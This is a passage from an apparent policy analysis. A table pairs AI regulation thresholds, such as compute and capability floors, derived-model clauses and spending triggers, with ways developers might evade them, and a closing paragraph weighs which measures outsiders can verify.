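| Compute floor | Trailing the leader, or scaling up to exempt other models | Copying with little compute | Undercounting compute to stay below the floor |
| Capability floor | Using less compute to escape | Stopping just short of a listed ability | Avoiding tests or doing badly on them |
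| Lighter duties for lower tiers | Holding back at the lowest line | Holding back at the higher ones | Clustering below several lines instead of one |
| Raising the floor only on evidence of safety | Waiting for the leader's progress to bring an exemption | Staying below the floor in the meantime | Giving officials only reassuring evidence |
| Permanent coverage | Waiting for the line to pass an ability | Staying below the first level covered | Keeping a new ability off the list |
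| Derived-model clause | Copying covered models | Copying exempt models, or borrowing ideas | Hiding where training data came from, or accusing rivals |
| Spending or revenue trigger | Splitting or renaming models | Copying cheaply | Buying work from outside, or trimming budgets near the line |

Most of the new incentives encourage companies to conceal something, so the rules depend heavily on what an outsider can check. Auditors already check large companies' spending and revenue, and cloud providers can confirm how much compute a customer used. A regulator can run its own capability tests if it has access to the model. The origin of training data is the hardest to establish, so a derived-model clause is a poor choice as the only protection against copying. A capability test would cover a dangerous copy even if nobody could prove where it came from.
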